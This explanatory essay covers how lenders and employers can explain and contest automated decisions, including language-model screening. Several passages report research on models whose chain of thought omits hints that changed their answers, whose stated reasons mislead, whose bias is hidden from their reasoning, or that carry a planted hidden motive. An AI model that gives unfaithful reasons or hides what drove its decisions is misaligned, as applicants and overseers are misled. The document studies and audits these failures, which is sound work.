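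The paper proposes replacing the list of scores with a table showing which variables influence which others, and after how long. Nobody has yet found a method that fills in such a table correctly in general, but the paper also describes a check that lenders can use now. If a payment is listed as having no direct influence, changing it while holding all the others fixed should leave the score the same. In the example account, changing month 2 from missed to paid raises the score by 1.28, so that payment influenced the score directly and belongs in the letter.

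## Explaining decisions made by a language model

An employer that screens applications with a language model can ask it why it rejected someone and send the reply to the applicant. The reply will usually be fluent and specific, but it may not give the real reason. The model writes it like any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next word, and a false reason can be as likely as a true one.

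A reason written after the decision is the easiest to get. By then the decision is part of the text the model is continuing, so the model can write a justification that fits without recovering how the decision was made. Reasoning written before the decision, usually called a chain of thought, can influence the outcome because the model computes its answer from that text as well as from the application. It can still leave out something in the application that affected the decision. Examining the network's internal activity avoids relying on what the model writes about itself, but it requires access to the numbers inside the model, which a supplier may not allow.

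### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and co-authors tested chains of thought by adding something to the prompt that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the correct answer in every worked example was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but the reasons in their chains of thought were about the merits of A and almost never included the pattern.

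In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, to test whether the chain of thought includes what influenced the answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. Whenever the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent of these cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did no more often.

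*Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates, though it used different questions and hints. The rate also depended on how the reasoning was classified. A Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7 percent of it as faithful, while a combination of text-matching rules and another language model classified 82.6 percent of the same reasoning as faithful. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Anyone who quotes such a rate should therefore read some of the transcripts first.

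Hints appeared more often in the chain of thought than in the final answer, so a lender that keeps only the answer discards the more informative text. However, the chain of thought may be getting less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

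### Predicting other decisions from the reasons

Planted hints are a narrow test, since few job applications contain one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decisions in similar cases. The observers were five other language models. Each first predicted the decision without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

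gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 84 percent with it, the gain is 0.04 / 0.2, meaning the explanation removed 20 percent of their errors.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real records. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Tasks included guessing from census data whether someone earned over $50,000 and predicting which employees would leave. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 36.5 percent, and chains of thought led to the same conclusion. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, so the written reasons carry information about how the model decides.

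But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. For the strongest models, the figure was mostly 6 to 8 percent. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it broke that principle by swerving, which again killed the men.

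Concealed prejudice doesn't seem to be the main reason the explanations mislead. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education, and no more likely when they differed in sex, race or age. These figures don't measure whether race affected the answers themselves.

### Names, colleges and job applications

Researchers can directly measure how a candidate's name affects a language model's hiring decisions by submitting the same résumé under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this and found racial bias that reversed direction from one generation of models to the next. An employer that upgrades its model therefore can't rely on a bias audit of the old one. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 models on 40 job descriptions. Recent models showed less gender and racial bias, but bias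 over educational background persisted.

Findings on gender are mixed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several audits that found models modestly favoured women. In one, the bias barely changed when researchers altered the rest of the résumé. Another study found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered wording of job advertisements when it assessed candidates. The direction of the bias may depend on how the employer words the task.

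A name test measures how a candidate's name affects a model's decision, without relying on the model's stated reasons. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks examined both the decisions and the reasoning. When they gave models realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also responded to indirect signs of race, such as the college a candidate had attended. Their chain of thought gave no indication of this bias, so an employer who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

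Researchers have studied lending much less. Guessing someone's income is related to making a credit decision but isn't the same task, so a lender has to measure how a name or an age affects its own model's decisions.

### Language models that only write the letter

A lender can keep the language model out of the decision and use it only to turn another model's attribution into prose. The language model can still misstate the attribution. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked such explanations, including some for personnel decisions. Almost all the explanations stated the predicted probability correctly, but the two smallest models correctly described whether a factor had raised or lowered the prediction only 71 to 76 percent of the time.

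The models' mistakes tended to sound plausible. GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote to employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. The most expensive models did much better. A lender can catch such errors before sending a letter by using software to compare the text with the correct values and signs, which it already has.

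A correct explanation may be incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals made by exact rule systems, including the US rules on public housing. One family had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred them. Gemma 4 12B cited only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home. In 37 percent of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, a person who changed everything the explanation cited would still have been refused. Asking the model to list every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve.

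### Tracing features and circuits

Anthropic researchers published the best-known way of following a single answer through a language model in March 2025. They call it circuit tracing, and it works roughly like this:

1. Train a second network to imitate the calculation inside each layer. It uses features, learned patterns of activity of which only a few are active for any one word, because these are easier to label than the original activity.
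2. Run the prompt and record the active features. Copy the attention weights from the original model, and add a correction for whatever the imitation gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the links as a graph.
4. Remove the weak links, group similar features, and check the graph by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

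For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the model used the Texas step. In a hiring model, an auditor could look for a path from an applicant's surname through nationality to a rejection.

Because the method copies the attention weights, its graph can't show why the model attended to one line of an application and not another. Relevance propagation has the same drawback when it holds those weights constant. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the method's developers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

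If Cammarata is right about neurons, the second network may be unnecessary. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they selected could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it. A supplier's assurance that it has trained a model to ignore nationality deserves suspicion, because the training may likewise have only hidden the model's use of nationality.

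Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) reports that Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025. An organization that has to answer an applicant within 30 days should not plan on having a complete account of the model's mechanisms.

### Translating internal activity into text

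Some newer methods try to identify what a model's internal activity represents at a given moment, without tracing the mechanism behind it. The Jacobian lens uses gradients averaged over many positions in text to read out concepts at the middle layers. The improved version that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* first sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity, which requires training examples with known answers.

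Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They make two modified copies of the model. The first turns a list of internal numbers, h, into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which they score as

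1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of h over many texts. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning a user whose first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a model with a planted hidden motive. An automated auditor found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent of the time without them.

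A description can get a good reconstruction score and still contain false statements. For a text about a dynasty, for example, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other means. The amount of computation required also limits the method, because the system writes hundreds of words or word parts for each position it reads.

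Descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the text. An auditor could use them to learn that a screening model has inferred an applicant's gender from an anonymized résumé, but this wouldn't establish that gender affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks provided better evidence on that point by removing the internal patterns associated with race and gender, which cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percent.

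Lindsey thinks translation into text is tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this. But the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are useful for finding things to test, but the reasons in a refusal letter need a stronger basis.

### Testing a written reason

Until better tools exist, it is safest to treat a model's written reason for a decision as a claim and test it by changing the input it cites. If the stated reason for rejecting a candidate is that they lack a driving licence, a reviewer can add one to the input and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

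Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applied this rule in an experiment where a model chose among encyclopedia entries, one of which answered a question. The model's stated reason for rejecting one film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Adding a sentence about the death made the model choose that film, while adding an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season did not.

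In three small open models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), but the effect didn't reappear in three other models. Irrelevant sentences also had more effect on a candidate criticized in the model's output than on one the output didn't mention, so some of the change came merely from editing the criticized candidate's profile. In about 32 percent of specific rejections, the output listed a fact as missing when the profile contained it.

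These results suggest a procedure for testing a refusal:

1. Check that the cited fact matches the record.
2. Change only that fact, and run the model several times on both versions.
3. Make an irrelevant edit of similar length in the same place, to see how much any edit disturbs the model.
4. If the decision doesn't change, alter all the cited facts together.
5. Change details that should not matter, such as the name or age, even if the reason doesn't mention them.

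Suppose a language model refuses the example account a loan in 19 of 20 runs and gives the missed payment in month 3 as the reason. The lender can test that reason by changing the payment to on time. The reason passes if, say, refusals fall to 6 of 20, while an irrelevant edit leaves them at 19. If changing month 3 makes no difference, the reason could still be true, because the missed payment in month 2 may be enough for a refusal by itself. But if changing only the surname reduces refusals to 11, a letter that mentions only missed payments is incomplete, and the lender should stop using the model for these decisions until it has found out why the surname matters.

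### What to log

To repeat a decision or test its reasons later, the lender needs a record of exactly what the model received and how it ran, because small details of the set-up can greatly affect the result.

| Keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including hidden instructions, policy text, retrieved documents and the applicant's record as sent | Moving an instruction into a separate message changed one model's probabilities about tenfold in over a third of Rastogi's comparisons |
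| The exact model version and the numerical precision of its weights | Using more precise weights shifted the share of explanations that gave workable advice by up to nine percentage points in two models that Arunkumar V tested |
| Sampling settings: temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing words), random seed, length limit and reasoning effort | One model reached the length limit in 13 percent of its answers in the same study, which can cut off a reason |
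| All the output, including the chain of thought and every repeated run | The final answer can omit influences that the reasoning mentions |
| The rule that converts the text into a decision | An early rule in Rastogi's study recorded the option that the model had just rejected in 17.1 percent of the responses that could be checked |
| Human edits and the results of any tests | A reviewer needs to know what the applicant received and whether anyone had checked it |

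If the supplier returns only a summary of the chain of thought, it should be labelled as a summary in the log, because a summary can leave out the sentence a reviewer needs.

With the randomness switched off, Rastogi's models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 checks. A lender can't count on this with a supplier's model, since some suppliers don't let customers set the temperature, which controls the randomness. If the lender can't set it, it should save the original output and report how often repeated runs agree. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the same model version available until the time for objections has passed. From December 2027, the AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, but a complaint about a loan can easily arrive later.

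## Turning the result into reasons and steps a person can take

An attribution that passes every test may still be only a list of numbers. For a model like Nubank's, the list can have over 2,000 entries, while a US refusal notice normally gives no more than four reasons. The lender has to turn the entries into those reasons, and how it does so can determine which reason comes first.

### From contributions to reason codes

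*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents a method from the bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference record that it would approve, then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the reference's score and the applicant's among the inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs the method for groups of related inputs, called factors. One factor might combine several measures of credit history. The factors with the largest contributions to the gap become the principal reasons.

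A lender could adapt this to a sequence model in four steps:

1. Combine the inputs that describe one event, such as the amount, date and description of a transaction.
2. Combine events of the same kind, such as missed payments.
3. Discard the factors that raised the score, and rank the rest by how much they lowered it.
4. Translate the highest-ranked factors into reason codes, the short standard phrases in refusal notices, and check that each phrase is true of this applicant's record.

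Combining events by date instead of by kind can produce the wrong reason, because good and bad payments cancel out. With a baseline of no information, the four payments in the example account contribute 0.512, −0.64, −0.8 and 1. Combined into a single factor called "payment history", they add up to +0.072, so payment history would appear to have helped the applicant and the lender would have no reason to give. Splitting the record into an older and a newer half isn't much better.

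| Baseline | Months 1 and 2 | Months 3 and 4 | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | −0.128 | +0.2 | Older payments |
| Average applicant | −1.050 | −1.240 | Recent payments |
| Paid every month | −1.28 | −1.6 | Recent payments |
| People who just passed | +1.024 | −1.6 | Recent payments |

When the baseline is no information, the top reason is the older half of the payment history, even though the missed payment in month 3 did the most harm. Combining contributions by kind of payment avoids this problem. The missed payments then contribute −1.44 and the on-time payments +1.512, and the notice lists only the missed payments.

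Grouping also affects how factors rank. Suppose the lender took off another point for heavy credit card use. Card use would rank first, at −1, if the lender listed the missed payments by month, at −0.8 and −0.64, but second if it combined them into a single factor of −1.44.

A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model takes off 6 points only if an applicant has a large card balance, has used most of the card's limit and has missed a payment. As separate inputs, each gets −2, so the two card inputs total −4. If the lender groups the card inputs before calculating, the group and the missed payment each get −3. A good reason to group inputs first is that changing one alone can create a record that no applicant could have. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) keeps a card's balance, its limit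 and the share of the limit in use together for this reason.

The choice of comparison group can change the top reason for a decision, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. In one example, a simulated applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 percent of their available credit. The late payments mattered most when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed. When the comparison was with people who had passed despite payment problems more like the applicant's, credit use mattered most, because those people used only 27 percent on average.

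Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the lender. They report that lenders commonly use values at or near the best possible, and suggest something like the median would be more reasonable. A near-perfect reference can make ordinary features look like faults. A lender could rank the factors against two reasonable references and, if the top factors differ, include both in the notice.

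Reasons also need careful wording because a factor's contribution to the score isn't a measure of risk. A model can count credit use heavily against someone even if credit use adds little information about default risk beyond their payment history. The lender can then accurately say that heavy credit use lowered the person's score, but may be wrong to say that it makes them likely to default.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

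Reason codes identify what lowered the score but not how much would have to change. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed what is still the basic way of calculating this. Their method searches for an altered record x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the score the applicant needed, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one, x. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the real record. If d is the total change in the example account's payment terms and λ is 10, the search ends at a score of 0.45, which is still a refusal. The method therefore raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

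The smallest change that reaches 0.5 can be impossible to make. Month 4's payment has the largest effect per unit, so the smallest change is to raise its payment term from 1 to 1.428. But the applicant already paid that month, and nobody can make 1.428 payments. If distance is measured by squared changes instead, all four payment terms rise by between 0.09 and 0.19, which is also impossible.

Schlegel and Seidl (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared methods for time series in *What-If Explanations Over Time*. Unconstrained searches of this kind can alter over 70 percent of the time points by tiny amounts. Evolutionary methods, which generate many candidate series and repeatedly recombine the best ones, alter as little as 10 percent, but can take minutes or hours per explanation. Schlegel and Seidl suggest that users may prefer a slightly larger change in one place. This is surely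 right for a payment record, where an applicant can make sense of "a payment in month 3" but not of 0.15 of a payment.

Several methods from 2026 try to keep the altered series realistic:

- *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) introduces a search that keeps the altered series similar to real examples that received the desired decision. Its measure of similarity, soft-DTW, allows for small differences in timing.
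- Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, restrict changes to the time steps that an attribution marks as important. They argue that a search without this limit tends to find meaningless noise that happens to fool the model.
- Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, train a network to propose the changes, so that no new search is necessary for each person. The network works on a compressed version of the series and earns a reward when its proposal gets the desired decision.

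Li and colleagues' method needs only the model's decisions, so a bank could use it on a supplier's model. Across 13 datasets, which included heart signals and sensor readings but no payment records, it reversed 95 percent of decisions on average. Its altered series generally looked more realistic than those from four older methods, but the total changes were larger because they spread across the whole series.

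### Steps that are still open

These methods alter the existing record. Doing so can explain a refusal but can't give the applicant steps to take next. Schlegel and Seidl warn against suggesting changes to past events, and find that current methods rarely account for what a particular user can change.

| Change to the example account | Score | Can the applicant still do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in month 2 | 1.352 | No |
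| Pay in month 3 | 1.672 | No |
| Settle a debt in month 4 | 0.768 | Only if a settlement can still count for month 4 |
| Pay on time in month 5 and reapply | 1.058 | Yes |

To find steps like the last one, the lender can keep the record x fixed and search for the future events a that take the least effort and satisfy f(x followed by a) ≥ 0.5. The lender has to define effort sensibly, since a missed payment and a changed address may be equally small changes to the data but differ in size for the applicant.

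A change that would have reversed a past refusal can be bad advice now. A settlement in month 4 would have reversed this one, but the applicant's score is now slightly above zero, and settling a debt would shrink it. A settlement now is neither necessary nor enough for approval. If the applicant pays on time in month 5, the score will be 1.014 with a settlement and 1.058 without one. If they settle a debt but miss the payment, the score will be −0.986.

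The lender also has to run the model on the record as it will look on the day the applicant returns. If the model used only the latest four months, the good payment in month 1 would no longer count by then. The score would be 0.648 instead of 1.058, which is still enough here but might not be for someone else.

### Two notices for the same refusal

The reasons in a US notice could be very short:

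> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are:
>
> - Missed payment in month 3
> - Missed payment in month 2

A real letter would also contain the standard legal text. The applicant can check whether they missed these payments. But the notice leaves out the two payments they made, the effect of the order, the score and the cut-off. It also doesn't say that paying in either month would have been enough, or that they could be approved next month.

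An account that follows the EU judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would be longer:

> An automated system refused your application. It used your last four monthly payments (paid, missed, missed, paid) and checked for a debt settlement on your record, but found none. On-time payments raise your score and missed payments lower it. Recent payments count more than older ones, and a settlement reduces the effect of everything before it. Your two missed payments cancelled out nearly all the benefit of the two you made, so your score was too low. If you had paid in either month 2 or month 3, we would have approved your application. If any of these entries is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

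This notice leaves out the formula and the cut-off, so the applicant can't recalculate the score. It doesn't give the source of the payment record or explain why the lender thinks old payments should count for less over time at this rate. It also contains no advice for the future, which the lender can add in one sentence.

### What legal experts thought of such explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked experts on the GDPR to judge explanations of a loan refusal. The researchers approached about thirty people, obtained nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. Each expert played the legal adviser of an imaginary bank. The bank used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and refused anyone with a high risk score.

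Every expert saw a chart of which inputs mattered to the model overall. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision:

- a chart of Shapley values
- altered applications that would have succeeded
- a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result.

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One remarked, "but I am a lawyer". The overall chart did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer. The altered applications helped people understand the decision, but the experts wanted to know how the software had chosen those applications. Opinions of the rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". The answers differed little between cases where the model had judged the customer correctly and cases where it had not.

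State and colleagues recommend explaining both the whole model and the individual decision, using charts and text together. The text should use plain language and generally avoid mathematics. They also suggest layering the explanation, so that a reader can start with a short version and open a longer one, and offering translations and audio to people who need them. Two of the interviewees wanted a justification as well as a description. The EU-style notice above would disappoint them because it describes how missed payments affect the score but doesn't justify that effect.

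The study can't show how common these opinions are. Only four experts judged the rules, and only six judged the altered applications. The researchers recruited through their own professional network, most of the participants were academics, and some of the questions were leading. The complaints are still worth taking seriously, because a bank's customers are unlikely to find a Shapley chart easier to understand than these experts did.

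### Explanation Cards

Readers can also understand every word of an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save the extra $10,000 over two years, and assumes that having more than $14,000 would do no harm and that being two years older won't matter. If the model is complicated, both assumptions could be false.

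An Explanation Card is an explanation with a statement of how far it holds. For a counterfactual, the lender checks three properties:

- **Monotonicity:** going further in the suggested direction still leads to approval.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** approval still follows if other inputs change within stated limits.
- **Stability around the input:** the same change would also work for similar applicants.

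Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in the sense of their earlier theory, even if it is correct for the one record it describes. Either kind of stability makes it informative, but the stable region can be tiny, so the card has to state that region's limits.

Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant with no savings is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The condition about the checking account is strange, and having to print it might well lead a lender to examine its model.

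The cards are designed for tables of fixed inputs, but the idea carries over to the example account:

> If you pay on time next month and reapply, we will approve your application. Settling a debt in the same month or making further payments on time will not change this. If you miss a payment before you reapply, we may refuse you again. This offer is valid for three months.

One more on-time payment is enough for anyone whose current score is at least −0.625, because 0.8 × (−0.625) + 1 = 0.5. The applicant's score is well above that minimum, so the advice would still hold if the score were somewhat lower.

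The sample card for Shapley values is meant for a doctor and is more technical. It plots the values for similar patients and adds two lines showing the largest and smallest effects of actually changing an input, such as age. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to predict what a change would do. The card is useful for a professional but too complicated for a refusal letter.

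### Whether applicants understand the notice

There is little evidence about what ordinary readers understand. State and colleagues cite surveys from 2021 and 2023 in which only 21 percent of counterfactual methods, and 20 percent of explanation methods in general, had been tested with people. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peter VanNostrand and co-authors in which people understood counterfactuals that gave a range more easily than those that gave a single value. This suggests that "at least 100 Deutschmarks" is easier to understand than "100 Deutschmarks". Nobody has yet tested whether Explanation Cards prevent misunderstandings.

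A lender can test its notices before sending them by asking readers questions with right answers, since asking whether a letter seems clear isn't enough. After reading the EU-style notice, for example, people should be able to say which payments counted against the applicant and whether paying in month 2 alone would have been enough. After reading the card, they should know what happens if the applicant settles a debt but misses the next payment.

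The test needs enough readers from outside the bank. If 80 of 100 readers answer a question correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With nine readers, as in the questionnaire for legal experts, it would be about 26 points, which is too wide to tell a good notice from a poor one.

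## Checking that the explanation lets a person contest the decision

An applicant can understand an accurate refusal notice and still have no way to show that the refusal was wrong. The notice for the example account lists missed payments in months 2 and 3. If the applicant did miss them, the notice shows only that the lender followed its own rule, and the applicant might still have repaid the loan if it had been granted.

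In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that researchers have worked mainly on recourse and neglected contestation. Someone who wants recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and tries to change both the decision and the facts behind it. In the example account, that means paying on time in month 5, which presumably also makes the applicant a better risk. Someone who contests the refusal believes they would have repaid all along, so they need evidence of a mistake, which advice about month 5 doesn't provide.

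### What counts as a mistake

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a lender by its own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who they are, so it accepts some risk and sets a cut-off, τ, for the chance of repayment. It doesn't know that chance either, so it relies on a model's estimate from the data on file. This gives three versions of the decision, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse:

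- d* = 1 if the person would in fact repay.
- d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment for someone with the person's true data, x.
- d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

Only the last is the decision the applicant receives. How strong a challenge is depends on which of the others it contradicts.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
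|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision differs from d*: the bank refused someone who would have repaid | Facts the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from d(x): the bank refused someone whose true data justify approval | Wrong data, conflicting models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar person | Counterfactuals, anchors |
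| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar person, perhaps without affecting any decision | LIME |

Most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a bank that cares about its own goals has a reason to reverse a decision at either of the top two levels. But a decision can meet the bank's standards and still be discriminatory, a problem Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

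### Why common explanations fall short

People usually spot a suspicious explanation because it conflicts with a rule of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues use a simple faulty model to show why this isn't enough. Suppose each applicant has a figure x equal to their true chance of repaying, and the cut-off is 0.5. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

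| Applicant's figure | True chance | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | No |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Yes |
| 0.8 | 80% | 40% | Refuse | No |

The applicants at 0.2 and 0.8 can both learn from a counterfactual explanation that a change of 0.06 would have got them the loan. Both can object that such a small difference shouldn't matter, and both would be right that the model makes a mistake nearby. But the bank wrongly refused only the applicant at 0.8. The mistake near the applicant at 0.2 is that the model approves someone at 0.26.

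LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one applicant, would show that above 0.5 a higher figure lowers the estimate. That relationship is wrong, because a higher figure means a better chance of repaying. But LIME gives the same slope for someone at 0.6, whom the bank correctly approves, so the slope alone does not show that a particular decision is wrong. Even the weaker conclusion that some nearby estimate is wrong is justified only if the linear model fits well.

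Anchors have a similar limit. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same, such as "anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets the loan". Someone who knows that applicants below 0.5 should be refused can tell that this rule is wrong for applicants between 0.25 and 0.5, but the rule gives the right result for an applicant at 0.55.

Similar oddities occur with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. The tree was right about 68 percent of test applicants, and approving everyone would have been right for 70 percent. The strange counterfactual was therefore a good reason to investigate the model, though it couldn't prove that this applicant deserved the loan.

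In the example account, a debt settlement in month 4 would oddly have led to approval, and the applicant could fairly ask why. If a settlement has no bearing on repayment, the lender is wrong about either the record with the settlement or the one without it, but the right decision might be to refuse both.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

If the applicant can prove that the record is wrong and they paid in month 3, the corrected score of 1.672 calls for approval, and the lender could uphold the refusal only by questioning its own model. But if the record had instead left out a settlement in month 2, adding it would lower the score to −0.312, and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of corrected or alternative records.

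**Conflicting models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a network starts from, and different choices can produce equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender's training process could just as easily have produced a model that keeps 0.3 of the past score instead of 0.8. The applicant's monthly scores would then be 1, −0.7, −1.21 and 0.637, and the lender would approve the application, as it would with any factor below about 0.40. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer 0.8, it refused this person because of an arbitrary choice.

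To measure the disagreement, the lender trains a random sample of models with the same process and calculates

θ = min(share that approve, share that refuse)

If 6 of 20 models approve, θ is 0.3. The share of models that are wrong about this applicant is 30 percent if refusal is correct and 70 percent if approval is correct, so the training process gets this person wrong at least 30 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that the refusal itself has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The estimate tends to be too low in small samples, and a lender that trains only one model will always get zero. The lender must choose the sample without looking at the applicant's record, or it could pick models that all refuse.

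This is weaker evidence than a corrected payment record. Almost anyone close to the cut-off will find some model that approves them, so a lender that gave way every time would in effect lower its cut-off. Disagreement between models seems a better reason for a person to review the case than for automatic approval. It matters more when the scores are far apart, as 0.072 and 0.637 are, because past data then provide little basis for deciding how long a missed payment should count.

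**Neglected evidence.** Suppose the applicant missed the month 3 payment only because the bank's system rejected the transfer. The record is accurate, but the model has no input for the reason. A reviewer who believes the applicant might treat that month as neither paid nor missed, which gives a score of 0.872 and approval. The applicant now has to explain why the new fact matters, and the lender has to judge the explanation, which reverses their roles.

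Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions use that evidence optimally. Real reviewers don't use evidence optimally. Applicants also tend to submit only evidence that helps them, so a reviewer should ask for the bank's transfer log as well as the applicant's account.

Together, these proposals would require a lender to show people their data, let them query the model, report how far comparable models disagree, and consider new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives people all these rights already. Their case is good for the right to have new evidence considered, because Article 22 includes a right to express one's point of view. It is weaker for the right to know how far other models disagree, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the procedure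 actually applied, and the lender never applied those models. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the work could be expensive, but say that a lender unable to support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

### When a counterfactual can start a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision, and require only that an explanation support a review. An explanation citing the German applicant's 38 Deutschmarks could well meet that standard.

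Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be sufficient grounds for a challenge by itself. Other cases need more evidence, such as that of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests. Even if a counterfactual showed that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have to prove that his illness caused the low result and that it didn't affect his ability to do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that could help him prove he was able to do the job, but another applicant with the same result might not.

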